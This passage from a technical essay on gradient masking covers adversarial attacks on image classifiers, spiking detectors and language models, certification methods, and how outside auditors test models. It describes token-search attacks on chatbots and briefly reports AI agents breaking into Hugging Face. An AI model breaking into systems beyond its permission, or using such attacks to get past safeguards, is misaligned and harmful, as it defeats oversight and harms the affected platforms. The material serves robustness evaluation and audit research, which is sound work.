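Suppose the correct logit is 5 and the largest wrong logit is 2. Raising one pixel's value slightly lowers both, but it lowers the correct logit three times as fast, so the loss gradient points toward raising the pixel. The effect soon levels off, and after the full permitted increase the logits are 4 and 1.5. Lowering the pixel by the same amount would have raised the correct logit to 6 and the wrong one to 7, which changes the label. An attack that tried only to raise the wrong logit would have found this adversarial example.

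Ma and colleagues built such an attack, which they called margin decomposition. The first 20 of its 100 steps use only one term of the margin loss, $z_{\max}$ in one restart and $-z_y$ in the next. The other 80 steps use the full loss. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks to zero.

On six of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, tested at a budget of 8/255, margin decomposition lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The table shows the accuracy of four of these six models and of one model with standard adversarial training.

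| Training method | PGD | Auto-PGD, ratio of logit gaps | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

The first four models look 15 to 28 points more robust than the standard one under PGD, but are about 8 to 10 points less robust under AutoAttack. AutoAttack does better than margin decomposition here partly because it targets each wrong class in turn. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own versions, no result changed by more than 0.4 points. An evaluator who already runs AutoAttack therefore gains little from the new attack, but one who runs only PGD could overstate a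 model's accuracy by more than 36 points.

Restarts don't solve the problem. On the model trained with adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps left accuracy at 70.70%, less than two points below its accuracy under ordinary PGD. The imbalance probably covers most of the permitted region, so a new starting point rarely escapes it.

One common cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to assign some probability to the wrong classes. Three of the four models used it. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing made PGD less effective but did not make the network more robust.

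They also propose a measure of imbalance. At every pixel value where the two terms disagree, they credit the net slope to the stronger term, then divide the larger of the two totals by the smaller. The ratio helps diagnose a failed attack but is a poor guide to robustness. One model had a higher ratio than the model with sensible adversarial training, yet kept over 11 percentage points more accuracy under the margin decomposition attack.

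All four models with imbalanced gradients passed the five standard checks for masking. The black-box comparison did not reveal the problem because its query attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient of the same loss that PGD uses and so fails in the same way. On the adversarial-interpolation model, PGD succeeded on 27.5% of images and SPSA on 24.8%. With the two-stage loss, SPSA succeeded on 40.3%, which would have been a clear warning.

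Ma and colleagues call imbalanced gradients a new kind of gradient masking, but this is a borderline case. The gradient of the wrong logit leads to adversarial examples, so the problem is how the attack combines the gradients. One could say much the same of a saturated model, where an attack on the logits also works. Whether or not this counts as masking, the evaluator's response is to try several losses.

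### Quantised and spiking networks

Developers often quantise a model, rounding the numbers inside it to a few bits, to run it on a phone or another small device. If they round only the weights, the output still varies smoothly with the input, and gradient attacks work as usual. If they also round the values that pass between layers, the derivative of each rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

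Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, warn that quantization creates only an appearance of robustness, because an attacker can make adversarial examples on a full-precision copy and transfer them. They also recommend expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT would not help against fixed rounding, but backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) would.

Spiking networks have the same difficulty. Suppose a unit sends a pulse once its charge reaches 1. An input of 0.60 per time step brings the charge to 1.20 after two steps, so the unit sends its pulse on the second step. An input of 0.59 produces a pulse on the same step, so this small change has no effect. An input of 0.49 brings the charge to only 0.98 after two steps, which delays the pulse to the third step.

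Developers train many of these networks by giving the jump a smooth substitute derivative, called a surrogate gradient. Attackers need one too, and Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found in *Attacking the Spike* that the choice of surrogate strongly affects attack results, even against adversarially trained spiking networks. Most evaluators reuse the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) calls this naive because it can produce ineffective attacks. That paper tries several surrogates on each image and counts the attack as successful if any of them works.

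No single surrogate seems to work best in every case. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a gradient computed from average pulse rates worked better than the usual pulse-by-pulse gradient. Jiang and colleagues later found that the pulse-by-pulse gradient did better by 14 points on one of their own networks. The surrogate also need not be part of the finished model, so an auditor who receives only the deployed network may be unable to see which one the developer used. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, by Lun, Feng and colleagues, addresses this problem.

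These problems make it hard to interpret reports that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks withstood attacks about as well as several leading defences. It attributes this to their sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero, and uses gradient norms to rule out masking. But a gradient can have a normal magnitude and still point the wrong way. The sparsity also comes partly from the surrogate, so it may reflect the attack more than the network. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still considered it unclear how well improved surrogates work in strong attacks.

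### A spiking object detector

Kang and Baek (2026) argue in *Fluently Lying* that EMS-YOLO, a spiking network, does not mask its gradients. EMS-YOLO draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. Mean average precision (mAP) measures its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, rewarding correct boxes with correct labels.

Ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 reduced EMS-YOLO's mAP from 0.528 to 0.042, yet 71% of its boxes remained, nearly all of them wrong. Under the same attack, a comparable ordinary detector lost over 99% of its boxes. A safety monitor that counts boxes would detect the ordinary detector's failure but might miss EMS-YOLO's.

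Stronger attacks lowered mAP slightly less. Auto-PGD with 100 steps left it at 0.056. The attack minimises the detector's total confidence in all its boxes, not its mAP, which explains this result more simply than masking does. Removing boxes is close to the attack's goal, and Auto-PGD removed 89% of them, compared with 29% for ten-step PGD. An evaluator who wants the lowest possible mAP needs a loss that also rewards wrong boxes and labels.

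Kang and Baek's main evidence against masking is that transfer attacks had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, while the white-box attack was highly effective. Transfer attacks often succeed against masked models, but Xu and colleagues found that adversarial examples generally transfer poorly between spiking and non-spiking networks. Transfer from an ordinary detector to the spiking EMS-YOLO would therefore probably have failed with or without masking. Query attacks on EMS-YOLO itself would be a better test, but Kang and Baek leave them to future work.

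They also designed an attack meant to disturb the charge of the spiking units. It lowered EMS-YOLO's mAP by 94.4%, compared with 92.0% for PGD, and made no measurable difference on three other spiking detectors. They take this to confirm that the gradients are informative. However, the gain over PGD on EMS-YOLO is only about 0.013 mAP, and the detector's mAP on clean images varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

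In Kang and Baek's results, ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of EMS-YOLO's boxes at a budget of 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and only 29.0% at 8/255. An attacker with the largest budget could have reused the images from the smallest and removed 75%. Kang and Baek interpret the drop as a change in how the detector fails, but 100 steps removed far more boxes at 8/255, so at least part of the explanation is that ten steps were too few. The attack's loss is not exactly the number of boxes, so the drop doesn't prove that the gradients are masked, but it weakens the case that they are not.

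The mAP of 0.042 shows that the detector is vulnerable, whatever its gradients are like. Masking would matter much more if Kang and Baek had claimed that the detector was robust.

### A partly discrete classifier

Wang (2026) claims in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that adding a new final stage to adversarially trained networks makes them more robust. The original network first guesses a label for each image in a batch. The new stage averages the features of the images that received the same guess, blends these averages with stored ones for each class, and gives every image the label of the nearest blend. A small change to one image can change its guessed label and shift the averages suddenly. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients.

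He therefore attacks two substitutes and tests the resulting images on the real model. The substitutes are the original classifier and a smooth copy of the new model that replaces each guess with a set of probabilities. He also runs the black-box Square Attack directly on the real model. The method can detect some false robustness, because it exposed an early version of the defence whose apparent robustness came from the guessing step.

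Under these attacks, the new stage raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. Wang ran 40 steps instead of AutoAttack's 100 and tested on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, or 2,500. The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is therefore about ten images.

The larger gains are too big to be due to chance, but they may come from an uneven comparison. Wang attacked the original networks through their exact gradients but had to attack the new ones through substitutes. If an indirect attack misses 2% of images that a direct one would break, robustness appears to rise by two points when it hasn't changed. Wang could estimate the size of this effect by attacking an original network both directly and through a similar substitute, then comparing the results.

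His smooth copy also changes the forward pass, but Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA works much better when the forward pass stays exact. His final protocol doesn't list an attack that uses the real guesses on the forward pass and the probabilities only on the backward pass, and Square Attack only partly makes up for this omission.

An image's label can depend on the other images in its batch, so the threat model for this classifier should also state the batch size and whether the attacker controls those other images.

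### Searching over words

A language model can have exact gradients that are still of little use, because the attacker has to replace whole tokens (words or parts of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. If an attacker replaces a token with embedding $e_u$ by one with embedding $e_v$, the gradient predicts this change in the loss:

$$L(e_v) - L(e_u) \approx (e_v - e_u)\cdot\nabla L(e_u).$$

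A gradient-based prediction of the loss is accurate for tiny changes to an embedding, but two tokens' embeddings are usually far apart. The loss may rise for the first tenth of the way between them and then fall well below where it started. On images, PGD can take a small step and recompute the gradient, but an attacker working with text has to make the whole jump because there is no token a tenth of the way from "good" to "fine".

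Trying every replacement avoids this problem, but the number of model runs quickly becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, searching one position takes 50,000 runs, and searching two positions together takes 2.5 billion.

Exhaustive search is still useful for testing attacks. The evaluator uses it on a small problem to find a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen output, then gives an attack the same problem. Because a solution exists, any failure is due to the attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran this test in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) and found that leading text attacks solved only a small share of the problems. The failure of those attacks against a chatbot was therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot was robust.

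Later attacks, such as greedy coordinate gradient, use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on a sample from the shortlist and keep the token that works best. This makes much better use of the gradient's rough predictions, although the shortlist may omit the best token.

Gradient-based attacks on undefended language models often fail to find adversarial prompts that exist, mainly because the permitted inputs are discrete. The same gradients would be much more useful if the attacker could change the embeddings directly. A strict reading of the definition would nevertheless count many of these models as masked.

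### Exact verification

A single adversarial example, found by any method, proves that a model is not robust on that input. Proving that the model is robust there requires a calculation that covers every permitted change to the input, and some models without useful gradients are simple enough for this calculation to be feasible.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, do this for boosted stumps, which add up the outputs of many one-question trees. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst total is the sum of the worst results for each feature:

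$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_k \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{s \in S_k} y f_s(x_k + \delta_k).$$

Here $F$ is the total, $y$ is the correct class (+1 or −1), and $S_k$ is the set of stumps that use feature $k$. If the result is positive, no permitted change alters the label. If it is negative, the calculation also gives an adversarial example.

Suppose a model answers "harmless" when the total is positive. A harmless file has feature values of 0.40 and 0.70, the budget is 0.10, and the model has three stumps:

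- Stump A adds 2 if the first feature is below 0.45, and otherwise subtracts 1.
- Stump B adds 1 if the first feature is at least 0.35, and otherwise subtracts 1.
- Stump C adds 1.5 if the second feature is at least 0.55, and otherwise subtracts 2.

The total starts at 4.5. The attacker can move the first feature between 0.30 and 0.50, and the sum of A and B is lowest when that feature is at least 0.45, where the sum is 0. The second feature can't fall below 0.60, so C always adds 1.5. The lowest possible total is therefore 1.5, which proves without using gradients that the model is robust on this file.

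Full trees are harder because one tree may split on several features. Computing the exact worst case for a large collection of trees can take too long, so Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst output of each tree separately and add these up. The true worst case can't be lower than this sum, but it may be higher. For the three stumps, the worst outputs are −1 for A, −1 for B and 1.5 for C, which add up to −0.5. This negative sum doesn't prove the model is robust, even though it is, because the sum combines outputs that can't occur together. They would require the first feature to be above 0.45 and below 0.35 at once.

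Ordinary boosted trees often place their thresholds close to training examples, so Andriushchenko and Hein train theirs to keep a wider margin. An earlier training method, in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), relied on approximations without provable robustness guarantees. Andriushchenko and Hein's trees had a provable robust error of 12.5% on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3 and 74.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to be at least 25.3%. Standard adversarial training scores about 44% under AutoAttack at the same budget, but that figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

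A general-purpose solver can give exact answers for some larger models. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) translates a model and its budget into a logical formula that is true only if an adversarial example exists. The solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The method worked on models with hundreds of trees and showed that a model's confidence in a label is a poor guide to whether the label is robust. For neural networks, Andriushchenko and Hein note that the computation exact methods require grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

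### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for much larger networks, but it changes the classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. Because the noisy copies are spread widely around the image, a small change to the image can alter each label's share of the votes only slightly.

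If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, then no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $\ell_2$ distance can alter the label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified distance is about 0.32. The formula uses only the network's labels, so it holds even if the network masks its gradients.

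The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p$ is above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 0.95, which is about the most that 100,000 copies can certify at that noise level.

On CIFAR-10, the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 permits changes of up to 1.74 in $\ell_2$ distance, so even this certificate doesn't cover all of them. More noise could extend the certificate, but the network would have to recognise much noisier images. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein called smoothing the only certification method that scaled to large networks, and described tight certificates for distances other than $\ell_2$ as an open problem.

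A certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a developer certifies the smoothed version and then ships the original network to save computing time, buyers get no guarantee.

### Why the CLEVER score is not a certificate

CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates how far away the nearest adversarial example must be. Suppose the gap between the two largest logits is 2, and the gap can shrink by at most 10 for each unit of distance. An adversarial example must then be at least 0.2 away. This would be a proof if the limit of 10 were certain, but CLEVER estimates the limit statistically from the size of the gradient at randomly chosen points near the input.

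Goodfellow showed how this can fail. He takes a network with no defence and puts a staircase function in front of it, which rounds each pixel value to one of a fixed number of levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, the rounding barely changes how the network operates on 8-bit images, and an attacker can still change each pixel by eight levels. But every gradient that CLEVER samples is almost certain to be zero, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant and therefore extremely robust.

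The theory behind CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. For a single pixel, if the ramps take up one millionth of the range, 1,000 random samples have about a 0.1% chance of landing on one. An image has thousands of pixel values, so its ramps would have to be narrower still to be missed as often, but the theory sets no minimum width.

Ordinary networks can cause the same error without a staircase if saturation makes their gradients round to zero. A user who knows about the problem may be able to remove its cause and get a reasonable estimate. However, as Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, so a good score could mean either that the model is robust or that the samples missed the steep parts.

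Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but to estimate how often a label occurs. The possible error in that estimate depends on the number of samples, not on the network. CLEVER uses them to estimate a maximum, which may occur in a region so small that no sample lands there.

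## What can an outside auditor test with the access it is given?

Many of the tests described so far require the model's gradients, and several require access to its individual components. Outside auditors rarely have either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current third-party evaluations are black-box, meaning the auditor sends inputs through an interface and sees only the outputs.

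### Levels of access

The table lists five levels of access and the masking tests that each one adds. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the auditor gets | Masking tests this adds |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Random sampling, the grey picture, transfer attacks, and label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack |
| Scores (logits or probabilities) | Square Attack, SPSA and loss-surface plots |
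| Gradients through an interface | FGSM against PGD, white-box against black-box attacks, PGD with larger and unlimited budgets, EOT, the similarity metrics, and most of the six indicators of attack failure |
| Weights and code | BPDA, a search of the code for rounding steps and cleaning loops, and exact verification of small models |
| Permission to alter or retrain parts | The binarization test, attacks on a copy without the suspect component, and comparison with a model retrained without the defence |

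An auditor may be able to alter a model without holding a copy of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any process on the model but not copy its weights.

The details of an interface can matter as much as the level of access. Suppose an interface rounds probabilities to four decimal places. If a change to the image lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99999 to 0.99997, the interface returns 1.0000 both times, and a score-based attack has no evidence that the change helped. An auditor should therefore ask for unrounded logits.

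To compare white-box and black-box attacks, the auditor needs gradients and ordinary queries for the same system. A provider might offer gradients for a research copy but allow queries only to the finished product, which filters out suspicious images. The black-box attack then has to get past the filter, while PGD, the white-box attack, does not, so PGD may succeed more often even if the model masks its gradients.

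The binarization test needs more than gradients. Its new readout computes a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot f^*(x)$, and PGD needs the gradient of that sum:

$$\nabla_x\big(w\cdot f^*(x)\big) = J(x)^\top w,$$

where $J(x)$ holds the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel value. An ordinary gradient interface for CIFAR-10 returns this product only for the ten lists of weights in the original readout. If the network has 512 features, the auditor almost never can build the new $w$ by combining those ten lists, so the interface has to accept a readout that the auditor supplies. An interface that returns only the features is still of some use. The auditor can train the new readout at home and test a black-box attack on it, but not PGD.

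Documents and time also affect what an auditor can do. If the documents show that the developer trained the model with a one-step attack, or with TRADES and $\beta = 1$, the auditor knows to look for masking from the start. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it, and treat time separately. They point out that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run AutoAttack on an image classifier, but leaves little time to adapt an attack to an unfamiliar defence.

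### What replaying saved examples can verify

A provider that refuses to share gradients may offer its own test results, together with the adversarial images its attack found. The auditor needs only the model's predicted labels to check those images. Suppose the provider tested 1,000 images, of which the model classified 900 correctly, and reports that PGD caused errors on 400 of those 900. The auditor submits the 400 adversarial images and confirms that each is within the perturbation budget and fools the model. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then at most 50%.

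But the provider also claims that the other 500 images withstood a good attack, and replay can't verify that. The provider could save the last image that PGD tried in each case, and the auditor could confirm that the model still classifies it correctly, but this check would also pass if PGD had taken no steps. Replay verifies only the adversarial examples that the provider reports, which nobody doubts because providers gain from finding few and have no reason to invent any.

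An auditor who relies on the provider's tests therefore also needs the attack code, the settings and the logs. If the logs record the loss and the predicted label at every step, the auditor can check for several of the indicators of attack failure, including silent success and incomplete optimisation, without access to the model.

The logs an auditor receives may be incomplete, even when the provider cooperates. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

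Auditors can catch misreported results with a spot check. They pick 30 of the 500 surviving images at random and watch the provider rerun the attack on them. If the attack had actually broken 10% of the 500, the probability that the sample includes at least one of the broken images would be $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. This checks that the provider reported the attack honestly, but the attack may still be weak.

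The provider has to give evidence that the attack is strong by showing that it works on a model known to be vulnerable. That model should contain the same defence, as it does in the binarization test, because almost any attack breaks an undefended network. When Zhang and colleagues ran that test on the ensemble defence, the original attack scored low, which was a reason to distrust the evaluation before anyone had written a better attack.

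An auditor who works through an interface also has to trust that it returns the model's actual response to each query. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. They trained small networks to detect this on simple classifiers with five input features. When the networks saw only labels, they did no better than chance at any query count or network size tested. Detection improved when they were also given the classifiers' logits and hidden layers. The developer in this experiment chose false answers that looked plausible, as a dishonest provider presumably would.

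### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even if customers can use the system only as a black box. Their main reason is that gradients make attacks stronger and more efficient, and many black-box attacks slowly estimate a gradient that white-box access would give directly. For example, a 100-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image takes 100 forward and backward passes through the network with white-box access, but would take 614,400 queries if it had to estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time.

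Square Attack needs only a few thousand queries, but it misses adversarial examples that the full AutoAttack package finds. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, an auditor limited to Square Attack would have measured an accuracy under attack nine percentage points higher than an auditor using the full package, even though nobody has found gradient masking in that network.

Casper and colleagues also value white-box access because it lets auditors test components separately and attack the model's internal activations. Attacking activations directly is easier than attacking through the input alone, so withstanding such an attack is stronger evidence of robustness. The method is especially useful for language models because activations, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. They add that white-box and black-box attacks on language models find different failures. Gradient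 searches tend to produce unintelligible strings that a person would never think to try.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets an auditor test how the system will behave in practice, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Gradient masking is a reason to want both black-box and white-box access, because a masked model may withstand PGD, a white-box attack, but fail against a black-box one.

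Providers object to deeper access partly because it can expose trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal the size of a model's hidden layers, and gradients can reveal more. In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so a single request reveals every parameter except the constant term. A deep network is much harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that access to some internal values might make it possible, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface both flexible and secure. Black-box access also carries this risk, since people have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

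A successful audit also creates a security risk, because it produces prompts or images that get past the safeguards, and these could leak from the auditor's files. Providers also worry that evaluators will carry knowledge to competitors. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators were discussing in October 2026 whether lab employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, and because contracts and confidentiality rules can bind auditors as they do in financial auditing.

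The burden falls mainly on the provider's staff, who have to set up the safeguards and supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think that standard procedures and a single contact person would reduce it, and that other industries have already solved most of the security problems. They may be too optimistic about gradient access to the largest models, where privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient.

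More data or computing power can sometimes replace deeper access. Goyal and colleagues measured this for three audit tasks. When they estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries helped much more than access to its hidden layers. When they tried to detect lies by language models, 100 examples with access to one hidden layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 examples without any such access. They didn't study adversarial attacks, where how well extra queries replace access depends on the defence. Extra queries can make up for missing gradients on a smooth model, but they help little if the model rounds its inputs or the interface rounds its scores.

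The access an auditor needs depends on the threat model in the claim. If a provider claims only that attackers with 10,000 queries will fail, an auditor with 10,000 queries can test that, and one with more can test it with a margin. If the provider claims white-box robustness, an auditor with black-box access can refute the claim by finding adversarial examples, but an auditor who finds none has tested only a weaker attacker than the one the claim describes.

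### Tests that the provider runs for the auditor

One way to give auditors white-box methods safely, according to Casper and colleagues, is to have the provider run the auditor's code. The auditor develops an attack on a mock version of the model and submits the code, which the provider runs on the real model, so the weights never leave the provider's servers.

However, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) object in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the provider has to read and approve the auditor's code. A provider that knows the attack in advance can adjust the model to block it without making the model more robust. To prevent this, the auditor can ask the provider to commit to a fixed version of the model before it reads the code, for example by handing over a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does).

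Adaptive attacks are also hard to carry out under this arrangement. The mock model may lack the component that masks the gradients, and the auditor will find this out only when the attack fails on the real model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tried several versions of their attack on the ensemble defence. If the provider had needed a week to approve each version, the audit would have taken over a month. The contract should therefore allow for many rounds, and the auditor should receive the loss at every step as well as the final accuracy.

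Auditors have less control when the provider also designs the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a "methodology review" of this kind for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released publicly. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them to cause harm. It ran the expensive retraining itself and gave outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the process in response to some of the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This kind of review works well for finding gaps in a plan, but reviewers can't find out whether a stronger attack would have succeeded unless they persuade the provider to run it.

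### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, which protects both sides' secrets even from the machine's owner. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side can check the hash before uploading anything, and the code runs only after both have approved it. This addresses the problem of an interface that answers with the wrong model, if both sides trust the chip's manufacturer and the software.

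OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in place. But the trial used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, without showing Google the prompts or the evaluators the weights. In one test, the evaluation institute AVERI used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. In another, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts.

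The protection was incomplete. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. The evaluators also had to trust Google about what the enclave was running, because Google's own services signed and verified that report.

Both tests used ordinary prompts. An enclave could in principle also run PGD, because it consists of standard library operations. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. An adaptive attack would add to that effort, because both sides would have to approve every new version of the attack.

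### Testing on site

An auditor who works at the provider's offices can examine the model directly while the provider keeps control of the machines. But such a visit can be very limited. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact their report.

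In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer visits by four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal evaluations. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the visitors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. The announced work concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the same access would allow almost every test in the table if the auditor could also run altered copies of the model.

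Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved. Such exclusions would matter a great deal in a robustness audit, because an auditor who is allowed to attack the classifier but not to read the code that prepares its inputs could easily miss a rounding step that masks the gradients.

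### Checking the auditor's work

Auditors' mistakes can make a model look more or less robust than it is. For example, the first attack on the ensemble defence exceeded the perturbation budget about tenfold. The auditor should therefore separate the attack from the scoring, as Zhang and colleagues did in their corrected evaluation. Ideally, a second person writes the scoring program from the threat model alone, without seeing the attack code.

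Only the saved images have to be within the budget, so the attack can leave the permitted region while it runs. One of the successful attacks on the ensemble spent 30% of its steps at three times the budget, another 30% at twice the budget, and the rest at the actual budget. The larger budgets helped it find promising directions.

Saving the attacked images can push them over the budget. If the budget is 0.031 and an attack uses all of it, each pixel value moves by about 7.9 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Saving to an ordinary image file rounds that to 8 steps, or 0.0314, which is slightly over the budget. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, may change the pixels by much more. The auditor should save the exact pixel values, or round the images inside the attack and check the budget afterwards.

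Randomised models need extra care because they may misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked every test image, including those that the ensemble had misclassified before the attack.

Auditors can test their whole procedure on a public model that many people have already attacked. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. If the auditor's program leaves it with 55%, the attack is probably too weak. If it leaves 20%, the program most likely exceeds the perturbation budget or scores the images incorrectly. This check takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the attack suits the defence in the audited product.

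Besides the attack settings, the published report should name the exact version of the model and the test images. It should also state the level of access and what the provider refused because, as Casper and colleagues argue, readers can't interpret an audit without knowing this. If the saved examples are too dangerous to publish, the auditor can publish a hash of the file and let a second auditor check the contents.

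Confidentiality terms may limit what an auditor can publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface and stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. In October 2026, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A robustness auditor should ask for the same right, and for permission to publish the attack settings. Publishing the number of steps and restarts would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, so a provider would find it hard to justify keeping them secret.

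## What do laws and standards require today?

A provider can usually refuse to share its gradients or attack logs unless a contract or a law requires it to. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that mentions adversarial examples by name. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from their faces.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

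Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The article uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples.

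Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers have to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these, but only "where appropriate". A provider could therefore argue that it needs no measure against adversarial examples because outsiders can't alter the system's inputs. It could also leave the model unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

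The article does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum accuracy. If one provider measures 73% accuracy under FGSM and another measures 45% under AutoAttack, both could claim an appropriate level of robustness, although the second system may well be more robust.

Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) interprets this requirement as an acknowledgement that both are still lacking.

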